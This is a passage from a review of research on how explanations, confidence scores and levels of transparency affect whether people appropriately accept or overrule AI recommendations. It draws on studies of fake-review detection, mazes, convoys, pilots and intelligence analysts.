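The same calculation applies to the 50 disputed applicants. A "yes" now means a recruiter keeps their own decision, which is a hit if the tool is wrong and a false alarm if the tool is right. Without explanations, recruiters kept their decision in 40 per cent of the cases where the tool was wrong and 30 per cent of those where it was right, giving a d′ of 0.27. With explanations, they kept it in 25 and 10 per cent of these cases respectively, and d′ rose to 0.61. The threshold for overruling the tool also rose, from 0.39 to 0.98.

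In this invented example, explanations made the recruiters both more discerning and more compliant. If they had become only more compliant, and still accepted 27 of the 30 good recommendations, they would have overruled about 3 of the 20 bad ones instead of 5.

### What happens when people see reasons?

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two rates on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI normally gets 86 per cent of such reviews right, but they picked reviews on which it was right only half the time. Everyone made a first judgement, saw the AI's answer and could then change their mind. About half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

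People who saw the highlighting switched to correct advice in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for those who didn't. They rejected wrong advice in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance without significantly increasing overreliance.

Without explanations, participants barely distinguished good advice from bad. They stuck to their own answer in 72 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 70 per cent of those where it was right. With explanations, the figures were 69 and 61 per cent, a modest improvement on a task that people find very hard. Final accuracy was 56 per cent with explanations and 54 per cent without, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

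Deciding before they saw the recommendation may have made people reluctant to change their answers, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. In many workplaces, people see the recommendation before forming a view and might be more easily swayed.

Explanations changed what participants did, but not how much they said they trusted the AI. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right and less likely to resist its advice when it was wrong.

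Other kinds of explanation can make people more likely to accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses the same two rates. Participants whose explanations included examples resisted wrong advice between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent less often than those with no explanation. They also switched to right advice more often than participants who saw feature attributions.

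In a larger set of experiments, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations more fairly by using questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. In earlier studies, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, for instance, people alone got 51 per cent right, the AI alone 87 per cent and people with the AI about 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results, and letting the AI decide alone would have worked best.

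Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Around 100 people took part in each version of each task, and they earned bonuses for accuracy. The researchers compared explanations with showing people only the AI's answer and its confidence, which is a higher standard than showing the answer alone.

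On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89 per cent. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they got 88 per cent. In all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement.

Explanations left overall accuracy unchanged, but they tended to raise it when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions. For the logic questions, a team member had written an argument for every answer option, so people saw a reasonable-sounding case for the AI's answer even when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to recognise, and the researchers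 suspect that participants learned to be wary after seeing a few.

The explanations that participants found more useful did not make them significantly more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI's help useful when it came with highlighting chosen by an expert, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The gap was similar on the other tasks.

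*Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that information about the AI's confidence improved reliance, while written explanations left it roughly unchanged. A confidence score gives people a reason to check some cases more closely than others. It helps less with machine bias, since a model can assign high confidence to recommendations that follow an unfair pattern.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations pooled more than 300 measured effects. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected performance on average. This average could hide benefits on some tasks and harm on others, as the book and beer reviews suggest.

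Newer evidence is slightly more favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from no improvement to 33 per cent. The effect is small. The share of correct decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points when people received undivided advice, and by 3.8 points when the AI split its advice into parts. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overruled wrong advice.

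These results suggest that adding reasons to a recommendation usually helps a little or not at all. Where it helps, most of the gain seems to come from people accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. None of these experiments gives much reason to expect that explanations in general will make people better at catching an AI's mistakes.

One reason may be that explanations can make people feel they understand more than they do. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports that explanations by analogy, and interfaces that let people discuss the reasons with the system, may create this illusion and lead to overreliance. For example, a recruiter who reads that payroll experience counted for 14 points may feel well informed about the applicant without learning anything new about whether they can do the job.

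### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often choose to rely too much on AI to save effort. They can check the AI's answer or work out their own, but accepting the AI's answer takes almost no work. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and if a right answer is worth the effort.

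They tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. On the small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the large mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who got the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got only the recommendation, and were more accurate overall. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is fairly quick.

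The format of the explanation mattered too. Another group, who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on), accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it drawn, and did no better than people without an explanation. The list contained the same information, but readers had to trace the route through the maze themselves.

In a follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result fits the theory, because the color change left them almost nothing to check.

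In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The drawn route helped again. The effect of payment suggests that a recruiter who has to review forty applications in a morning, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, has little incentive to use even a good explanation.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers built the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas a real AI system may justify a wrong recommendation with an explanation that looks sound. Everyone also understands that you cannot walk through the walls of a maze, while recruiters may disagree about whether a fourteen-month gap should count against a candidate.

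### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld turn this into a general theory that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a large maze, which may take a long search to find but which anyone can check by following it. When the AI does the search and the person checks the result, the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

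Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, which may not show whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence that praises the special effects. The AI did use that positive sentence, but the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia settles the question. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the type of explanation cannot account for the difference in how well they let users check the answer.

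To support the theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and recorded whether people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 cases they did not. In three others they did, but so did people who had only recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. The other five, which involved mazes, factual questions and multiple-choice questions, were clear successes. They were also the only cases in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer.

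This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and some of their decisions were debatable. For example, two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table counts the explanations as verifiable in the successful experiment, where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the unsuccessful one. A stronger test would have independent judges rate the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

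Fok and Weld's standard of success is also demanding. In the hotel review experiment, highlighted words could not prove that a review was fake, yet they helped people become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. Fok and Weld would still count this as a failure because people with explanations didn't outperform people working alone. The small gain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise suggests that explanations can help somewhat without being as conclusive as a route through a maze, although this depends on what those explanations let people check. The theory is more convincing as an account of when explanations help a lot than as a claim that they otherwise don't help.

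Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification. They expect a drawing of 90 per cent of a route to still be useful, because it would leave the user little work. Allowing for degrees makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a supporter can blame a disappointing result on an explanation that did not make checking easy enough.

Some explanations let people verify only one kind of answer. If an AI shows a valid route through a maze, there is a way out, but if its route crosses a wall, there may still be another. An explanation can also reveal a fault in the AI's reasoning when its answer is right. Someone who sees a medical AI base a diagnosis on a mark outside the lung has good reason to be suspicious, but the patient may still have the disease. The user then has to work out the answer without help, and may wrongly reject the AI's.

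Recommendations raise a further difficulty because they usually imply that one option is better than the others. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which a person must find the nearest. A drawing of the route to the recommended exit proves that the exit can be reached, but doesn't show how far away the other two are. They predict that an explanation would help only if it showed the shortest route to all three. They had not tested this, but the point applies to many of the systems in the previous section. An air traffic controller, for example, may be able to confirm that a proposed landing order is safe, but not whether another order would land the planes sooner.

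The résumé tool's breakdown lets a recruiter catch a misread date, but it gives almost no help in judging the recommendation itself. It is much harder to tell whether six years of payroll work deserve 14 points, and nobody can know in advance whether the applicant will do the job well.

Fok and Weld also argue, only for people deciding individual cases, that it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what produced the output. For example, a route through a maze is equally useful however the AI found it. They accept that explanations may serve other purposes, such as auditing a model. Faithfulness matters a great deal to someone looking for machine bias, because they need to know what the model actually used.

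### A chatbot that cites its calculations

Data analysis is a promising place for explanations that people can verify, because many answers are numbers from a definite calculation. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses how people use a website. If it reports that 31.3 per cent of South African mobile visitors abandoned their shopping carts, the user can hover over the number to see that the chatbot selected mobile sessions from South Africa, found that 67.3 per cent of visitors added something to a cart and 36 per cent reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

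The researchers compared these citations with program code, which many chatbots offer as an explanation, and with no explanation. They ran two experiments, each with 90 people divided equally between the three versions. Participants read ten statements about an online shop and rated how accurate each seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

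| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People without an explanation had no way to tell which statements were wrong, and on average they rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. People given citations rated the correct statements high and the wrong ones low, which seems to support verifiable explanations strongly.

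However, the system in the second experiment acted as a fact-checker and had already marked the mistakes, showing wrong claims and the conflicting data in red. For example, one statement gave a ratio as more than 2,000 when the calculation produced 1,844. Participants only had to believe the red marking, which was always correct. The experiment shows that people respond to a reliable error detector, much like those who saw the blue line in the maze. It doesn't show whether they would have found the mistakes by reading the steps themselves, or how they would have reacted if the fact-checker had missed one.

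The results for code are more informative on this point because nothing in the code was marked. People who saw the code rated the wrong statements at 0.03 on average, well below the 1.63 from people with no explanation, so some of them probably found errors. But an average so close to zero means that, as a group, they didn't reject the wrong statements. The facts seemed accurate to one participant because they mostly matched the code and its output.

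Code also raised people's ratings in the first experiment almost as much as citations did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it had no coding experience or described themselves as beginners. They may have read the printed results and the comments in the code, which would have been a sensible way to check, or the presence of code may have been enough to reassure them. We can't tell from the ratings which of these happened.

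Law and colleagues measured how accurate the statements seemed, which they note may not predict whether people make better decisions. They also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) on general factual questions, in which links to sources led people to rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. This effect is closer to what a recruiter would need from a link between "strong payroll experience" and the relevant lines of a résumé.

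How much people rely on an AI may depend on whether they turn to its explanations or to the underlying evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations is fairly weak. People who already doubt an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence.

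## Does showing more detail lead to better decisions?

Most of the experiments so far compared giving users an explanation with giving them none. A designer who can offer several levels of detail also needs to know how much to show. The most direct evidence comes from research on people who supervise drones, convoys and aircraft. In these studies, experimenters set the amount of information instead of letting users choose it.

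### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army. Like Sanneman and Shah's later framework, it adapts Endsley's three parts of situation awareness:

- *Level 1* shows the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- *Level 2* adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
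- *Level 3* adds what it expects to happen, the chance of success and any uncertainty about these projections.

Suppose a system proposes sending a drone to search a harbour. Level 1 shows which drone would go, its destination and its route. Level 2 adds that this is the nearest drone with a night camera. Level 3 adds that it should arrive in twelve minutes and has a 70 per cent chance of finishing the search before its battery runs low, but that the wind forecast is doubtful.

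In Endsley's theory, each part of situation awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects, and not every situation requires all three. Someone short of time may need only the proposal and its likely outcome. Experimenters still tend to add the levels in order, so each step gives people both more information and a new kind of information. If decisions improve, it is hard to tell whether the amount or the kind of information was responsible.

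Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust, because learning more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less. Their aim is appropriate reliance, though they use a different term for it. They expect extra information to increase workload because there is more to read, although the system can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

### Adding reasons, then uncertainty

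In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people who commanded several kinds of unmanned vehicle with help from a software agent. They compared Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2 together, and all three levels.

According to a passage the National Academies committee quotes from the paper, adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2 per cent, but correct rejection by another 14 per cent. The passage doesn't include starting rates or specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If people had been rejecting half of the wrong advice, an increase of 12 percentage points would take them to 62 per cent, and a relative increase of 12 per cent to 56 per cent.

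On either reading, the information about uncertainty helped almost only when the advice was wrong. This is unusual, because explanations in the previous section mostly led people to accept more good advice. Information about the AI's confidence also improved reliance more than reasons did in that section. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment also trusted the agent more at higher levels and did not report a heavier workload.

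Uncertainty has to be in a form people can use quickly, though. The National Academies committee describes a 1994 experiment in which Endsley and Kiris displayed a system's confidence as percentages, bars, rankings or categories such as "high" and "low". The advice did not significantly improve performance, and most of the formats slowed people down. People decided slightly faster only when they saw the categories, compared with seeing no confidence information.

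### When more reasoning made things worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 60 people each. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles along a planned route. When a map icon marked a possible hazard ahead, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. Messages from a commander revealed whether the hazard was real or had cleared. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and six were wrong. Participants had enough information to spot all six, but they were also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from command.

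The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a potential roadside bomb. The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

| Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | First experiment (map showed hazards on the current route) | Second experiment (map showed hazards on both routes) |
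|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the report | 2.65 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, people who saw a reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't. They rejected only slightly more good ones (1.10 out of 12, compared with 0.85). So they were better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious. Fok and Weld's theory of verification would explain this. A reason that names the hazard makes the suggestion easier to check, because the participant knows which of the commander's messages to look for.

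Also showing the age of the report undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues had predicted this because they expected too much information to overwhelm people, but their workload measurements give this explanation little support. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did pupil size or the number and length of glances. If anything, the group with the most information reported the least time pressure and frustration.

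The researchers' preferred explanation is that it was unclear what the report's age implied. A four-hour-old report of a bomb may still be accurate, and RoboLeader gave no confidence rating. People who were unsure how to interpret the age may have deferred to the agent. The experiment did not test this directly, but this explanation would reconcile the result with that of Mercado and colleagues. Their agent showed its uncertainty explicitly, whereas people in Wright and colleagues' experiment had to judge for themselves how much to doubt an old report.

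Wright and colleagues describe accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour. In this field, complacency means failing to check an automated system properly, and it is most likely when people are busy with other tasks and the system is usually right. But someone could also check carefully, misjudge the evidence and accept a wrong suggestion. The researchers used decision times to help tell these cases apart, assuming that complacent people decide quickly. In the first experiment, however, the group that made the fewest wrong acceptances also made them the fastest (6.1 seconds on average, versus about 8 in the other groups). Either those few errors were careless, or speed is a poor sign of complacency.

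A designer who chose between the three versions by their trust or usability ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best performance. The group that performed best gave RoboLeader the lowest trust score, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 for the group without reasons and 61.6 for the group that saw the age of reports. It also rated the system as the least usable. Similarly, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reported that operators of another interface for managing unmanned vehicles performed better when it displayed uncertainty, even though this appeared to make it less usable.

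### What the operator already knows

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the current route. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, covering every hazard on both routes and how the agent had weighed them. This time the three groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

Among people who saw no reasons, those in the experiment with the sparse map accepted 3.25 wrong suggestions, and those in the experiment with the fuller map accepted 1.00. The fuller map therefore seems to have helped about as much as a reason did in the first experiment. This is the most useful comparison, but it is weaker evidence than a difference between groups in one experiment, because the researchers recruited new people for the second one.

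Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, compares the two experiments in more depth. Among people who saw a reason but not its age, the fuller map did not change complacent behaviour. The reason and the map may have helped in much the same way, so that people who had one gained little from the other. Wright also found that people with the fuller map rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations, whatever reasoning they saw, which would make their decisions worse wherever the recommendation was right.

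If this carries over to hiring, a recruiter who has just read an applicant's résumé would gain less from the tool's reasons than one who has seen only the score. But recruiters differ in their mental abilities, as the participants did. In the first experiment, people who were good at picturing objects in three dimensions made better use of the reasons. In the second, people with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, accepted more wrong suggestions.

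### Does more detail replace checking?

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues recorded what 12 airline pilots looked at before deciding. At a simulated ground station, the pilots had to find alternative airports for six aircraft under time pressure. An automated planner recommended an airport for each. At the lowest level of detail, the pilots saw the recommendation with basic facts such as runway length. At the middle level, they also saw the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and at the highest level, the reasons behind that figure.

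At the lowest level of detail, pilots looked up the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62 to 65 per cent of the time. At the two higher levels, they checked only 28 to 44 per cent of the time and trusted the planner more. Once pilots had the percentage, the written reasons made little or no difference to how often they checked.

The percentage did help pilots decide where to look further. When it was high, they considered other airports 38 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when no percentage was shown. When it was low, they still considered other airports roughly three-quarters of the time. This is a sensible way to divide attention between six aircraft, provided the percentages are right.

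The planner always recommended the best option by its own calculation, so the experiment could not show whether checking less would have led the pilots to miss a bad recommendation. Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency increased agreement with the planner, but their own test found no significant effect on agreement. The evidence that transparency increased trust and reduced checking is stronger.

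### What the reviews find

Reviews of this research are more favourable than Wright's results. They generally find that people who see more of a system's workings use it more accurately, without taking longer or feeling busier. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review by Wickens and colleagues, who examined 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for being "out of the loop". People are out of the loop when they only supervise a system, lose track of what it is doing and cannot step in effectively when it fails.

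Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, combines a systematic review of such experiments with new work on ships that steer themselves to avoid collisions. It concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important condition for safe and effective supervision. In the experiment, reported by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The amount of insight they received affected their situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload.

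In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) simulated an assistant that assigns unmanned vehicles and a system that holds vessels in position. Higher transparency was associated with lower workload, better awareness and better performance. But the committee also cites a study in which displaying uncertainty increased workload, and others in which too much information harmed some types of people.

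The reviews can support giving operators some insight into a system, but they don't show that each additional detail helps. The committee found that experimenters had tested very different kinds of information and called them all transparency, and it called for research into which kinds are worth showing. The designer of a résumé tool can't use an average over such studies to decide whether to add a sixth line to a list of five.

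Many of these experiments also involved hazards, vehicles and routes, and operators usually have other evidence about these. Participants in Wright and colleagues' study could compare the reason for a recommendation with a message from the commander. A recruiter has no similar evidence for deciding whether a fourteen-month career gap deserves a 9-point deduction.

### Splitting a recommendation into parts

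*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested two ways of adding detail to an AI's recommendations. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with help from an AI that considered photographs and technical specifications. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both additions. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

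| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People who saw the most detail made the most correct decisions, but they also overruled the fewest wrong verdicts. People who saw separate verdicts overruled 35.8 per cent of wrong verdicts, compared with 41.9 per cent among those who didn't, a statistically significant difference. With written explanations, people overruled 37.7 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent without them, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

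Measured with the signal detection formulas from the previous section, participants' ability to tell wrong advice from right barely changed between the top and bottom rows of the table (d′ rose from 0.30 to 0.38). Their threshold for overruling the AI rose much more, from 0.31 to 0.56. Most of the improvement therefore came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. All four groups still scored below the 75 per cent they would have achieved by accepting every verdict. The same extra detail might have lowered the score if the AI had been less accurate than its users.

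Seeing that the two verdicts conflicted made almost no difference to how often participants overruled wrong verdicts (46.7 per cent, compared with 46.2 when they didn't see the conflict). The researchers had expected separate verdicts to be most useful when they conflicted, because a conflict might alert people to a doubtful case. Seeing that the two verdicts agreed had a large effect. People followed right advice more often (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8) and overruled wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5).

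In this experiment, the AI was wrong just as often when the two verdicts agreed as when they conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants may have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same language model. A model that has learned a bias could repeat it in both. In the résumé tool, for example, separate scores for "skills" and "career history" might look like two reasons to reject an applicant when both partly reflect the same career gap.

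The experiment could not show whether people would learn to heed conflicts that did predict errors, because the researchers held accuracy constant. Participants also never learned whether their decisions were right. One explanation was based on the photographs and another on the specifications, but neither covered why the two answers differed, so participants had to work that out. The researchers suggest explaining the disagreement instead, or showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement does not reassure people without good reason.

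### One route or several

In these experiments, more detail usually meant more information about a single recommendation. Friesen and colleagues (2021) instead varied the kind of information, in a study of helicopter pilots that the National Academies committee summarises. One version of their advisory system generated a specific flight path, which pilots tended to follow even when other available paths would have saved fuel and time. Another version showed the constraints on the flight and several possible paths, and pilots using it were more likely to choose the best one.

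A longer explanation of the single path might not have helped, because it could have justified every turn without revealing that a shorter path existed. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits presents the same problem. The pilots who saw several paths could compare them.

Pilots whose display showed the constraints saw more options and had no single recommended path to start from. Either difference could explain their better choices.

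A résumé tool could use this idea by showing the job's requirements and how each applicant near the cut-off meets them before it recommends anyone. The recruiter would have to compare more, and forty applicants are harder to take in than a few flight paths. But a recruiter who sees an applicant with 58 points next to one with 62 can at least ask what separates them.

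## What happens when users choose how much detail to see?

In most experiments so far, researchers decided how much detail each person saw. With a layered explanation, the user decides, and may read one line and move on. The deeper layers can help only if people open them, and they help most if people do so when the advice is wrong.

### What people say they would open

Researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen built RIMA to recommend tweets and scientific papers that match a researcher's interests. In the version for tweets, coloured bands link each tweet to the user's interests, and a score shows how well it matches them overall. Clicking "Why this tweet?" opens a grid that compares each interest with each keyword in the tweet. A further click opens a flowchart of the algorithm with example values.

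In *Is More Always Better?* (2022), Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues asked 31 people to rate all three levels. Of the 26 who commented on having several levels, 23 liked being able to choose. A few would have preferred the system to pick one explanation for them. People who enjoy mental effort were less satisfied with the flowchart than the others were, even though it might seem best suited to them. Several complained that it was hard to read, or that it used example values instead of their own data.

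Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Input or Output*, reported further ratings, evidently from the same 31 people. Participants rated the most detailed explanations least useful for judging recommendations quickly, at an average of 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the basic ones. The level of detail had no overall effect on trust, satisfaction or how transparent the system seemed.

The researchers had told everyone to look closely at each explanation, so these ratings don't show who would open a layer unprompted. Interviews in *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) provide slightly better evidence. The 14 students and researchers interviewed had tried a version of RIMA that recommends papers. Most said they would open the advanced level at least once, but not often. Eight thought the middle level was enough for deciding whether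 a paper was relevant. Four said they turned to it when a recommendation looked irrelevant, and a participant in the earlier study similarly wanted more detail "when something goes wrong".

That works for a paper on the wrong subject, because readers can see the mistake in the title, but it works less well for an unfair résumé score, which may look reasonable.

An explanation may also affect people differently when they have to request it. For *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) created websites for a fictional insurer, and 235 people each visited one to get a car insurance recommendation. The explanation was either 53 or 398 words long, and it either appeared automatically or opened when the visitor clicked a button.

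When the explanation appeared automatically, people who got the long version felt they understood the system better than those who got the short one (average ratings of 3.88 and 3.62). When people had to click a button to see it, the length made almost no difference (3.59 for long and 3.64 for short), perhaps because some of them never clicked. The button did make people feel more in control. In an earlier experiment with 249 people and a fictional health service, where everyone saw the explanation automatically, more detail also made people feel they understood the system slightly better.

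None of these studies measured whether people made correct decisions. The RIMA studies collected opinions about explanations. Nizette and colleagues measured trust, acceptance and intention to buy, so an explanation that persuaded someone to buy unsuitable insurance would have scored well.

### A test of choice among intelligence analysts

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, did measure accuracy. Hood ran four experiments as a research fellow at the US National Intelligence University, two of them on the level of detail.

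In the first of these, 75 analysts with experience of satellite imagery had to count the four-door sedans in four blurry images, with help from what they believed was an AI system. One group saw only the AI's count. The other saw a table of counts and statistics for six models, and had to find the model with the lowest values on two measures of fit and read off its count. In the sample image, the six counts ranged from 4 to 26, and the best-fitting model's count was 4.

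Only 47 of the 75 people finished. Among them, those with the detailed format were off by 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 for those with the simple one.

The second experiment added a choice of format. Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to count spelling and grammar mistakes in four texts. Everyone learned about both formats beforehand. Half could choose between them, and Hood randomly assigned the other half to one. According to the main text, 68.1 per cent of those with a choice took the simple format, but an appendix gives 38 of the 55 who finished, which is 69.1 per cent.

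| Average error in the count | Simple format | Detailed format |
|---|---|---|
| Hood assigned the format | 4.83 | 3.04 |
| The participant chose the format | 3.35 | 3.46 |

These averages come from another appendix. The main text reports 3.90 and 3.30 both as the errors for the two formats and as how much people said they relied on the AI. The appendices show that these numbers measure reliance.

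On these figures, people who chose either format did about as well as people who had to use the detailed one. Hood concludes that allowing a choice may matter more for accuracy than adding detail to explanations. If so, designers could offer several levels of detail and let most people stay with the least detailed one without losing accuracy.

The experiment is too weak to show that giving users a choice of format reduces their errors. It randomly assigned who got a choice, but those participants then picked their own format, and the ones who picked the simple format might have done well with it even without a choice. A fairer comparison is between everyone who had a choice and everyone who didn't, and the difference in errors between those groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

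Even this comparison is doubtful because so many people dropped out. Of the 62 people with a choice, 55 finished (89 per cent), compared with 28 of the 62 without one (45 per cent). The 28 were split evenly between the two formats, so each figure in the table's top row is based on about 14 people at most. If the less careful participants dropped out, the 28 who stayed would have been unusually careful, and choice might be more helpful than it looks. But if careful people left because they found the AI useless, choice might be less helpful than it looks.

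The difference in completion is the most solid result, since it counts everyone who started. But choice may not have made people keener. Participants without a choice had just learned about two formats, then had to use the one Hood gave them, which may have annoyed them. In the satellite experiment, where people knew of only one format, 63 per cent finished, but this comparison is only suggestive because the people and the task were different.

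A larger problem is that participants could use the detailed format to look up the AI's count but not to check whether it was right. The format was an invented table of model statistics, with rows such as "Shadow Incidence", and nothing in it pointed to a particular car in the image. By Fok and Weld's standard of verification, it was hardly an explanation.

The advice was also artificial. Hood generated the AI's counts at random so that they averaged to the right answer across the sample, but any single count was unrelated to the truth. A participant's best strategy was therefore to ignore the AI and count. People with the detailed format may have done better because the table put them off using the AI's advice or made them concentrate. Hood favours the idea that people with a choice worked harder, though they spent no more time on the task.

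This design also rules out the measures of appropriate reliance from earlier sections, which require some advice to be right and some wrong. Hood measured reliance by how close people's answers were to the AI's, and found no significant difference between formats or between people with and without a choice. Yet people with a choice reported relying on the AI more than those without one (4.12 versus 3.08 on a seven-point scale). Two tables in the same appendix contradict each other on which format made people report more reliance.

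In the other two experiments, 103 and 157 online participants looked at film posters and decided whether a studio should produce the films. An AI gave its advice in words ("likely") or numbers ("75-percent probability"), and this format either stayed the same or changed after the practice round. Hood also gave some participants tips that helped them pass a test, which led them to believe they were good at the task, and gave others useless tips.

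People who considered themselves non-experts accepted more advice when its form had changed. In the first of these experiments, they accepted 4.9 recommendations on average, compared with 3.8 when the form stayed the same. In the second, the figures were 4.5 and 3.9. The change made little difference to self-described experts. The task had no right answers apart from what most other people chose, so these results can't show whether accepting more advice was a mistake. But they suggest a risk in adaptive explanations, which may change form between cases without the user asking.

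### Asking the system questions

An on-demand explanation can also be a set of questions. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered et al., 2020) compared two ways of presenting a system's reasons in a simulation with several vehicles. Some operators had to step through the explanation in a fixed order, while others could request the parts they wanted. The second group trusted the system more and performed at least as well. This is a reasonable argument for letting busy people skip what they don't need, but it doesn't show that the operators would have asked about a fault they hadn't noticed.

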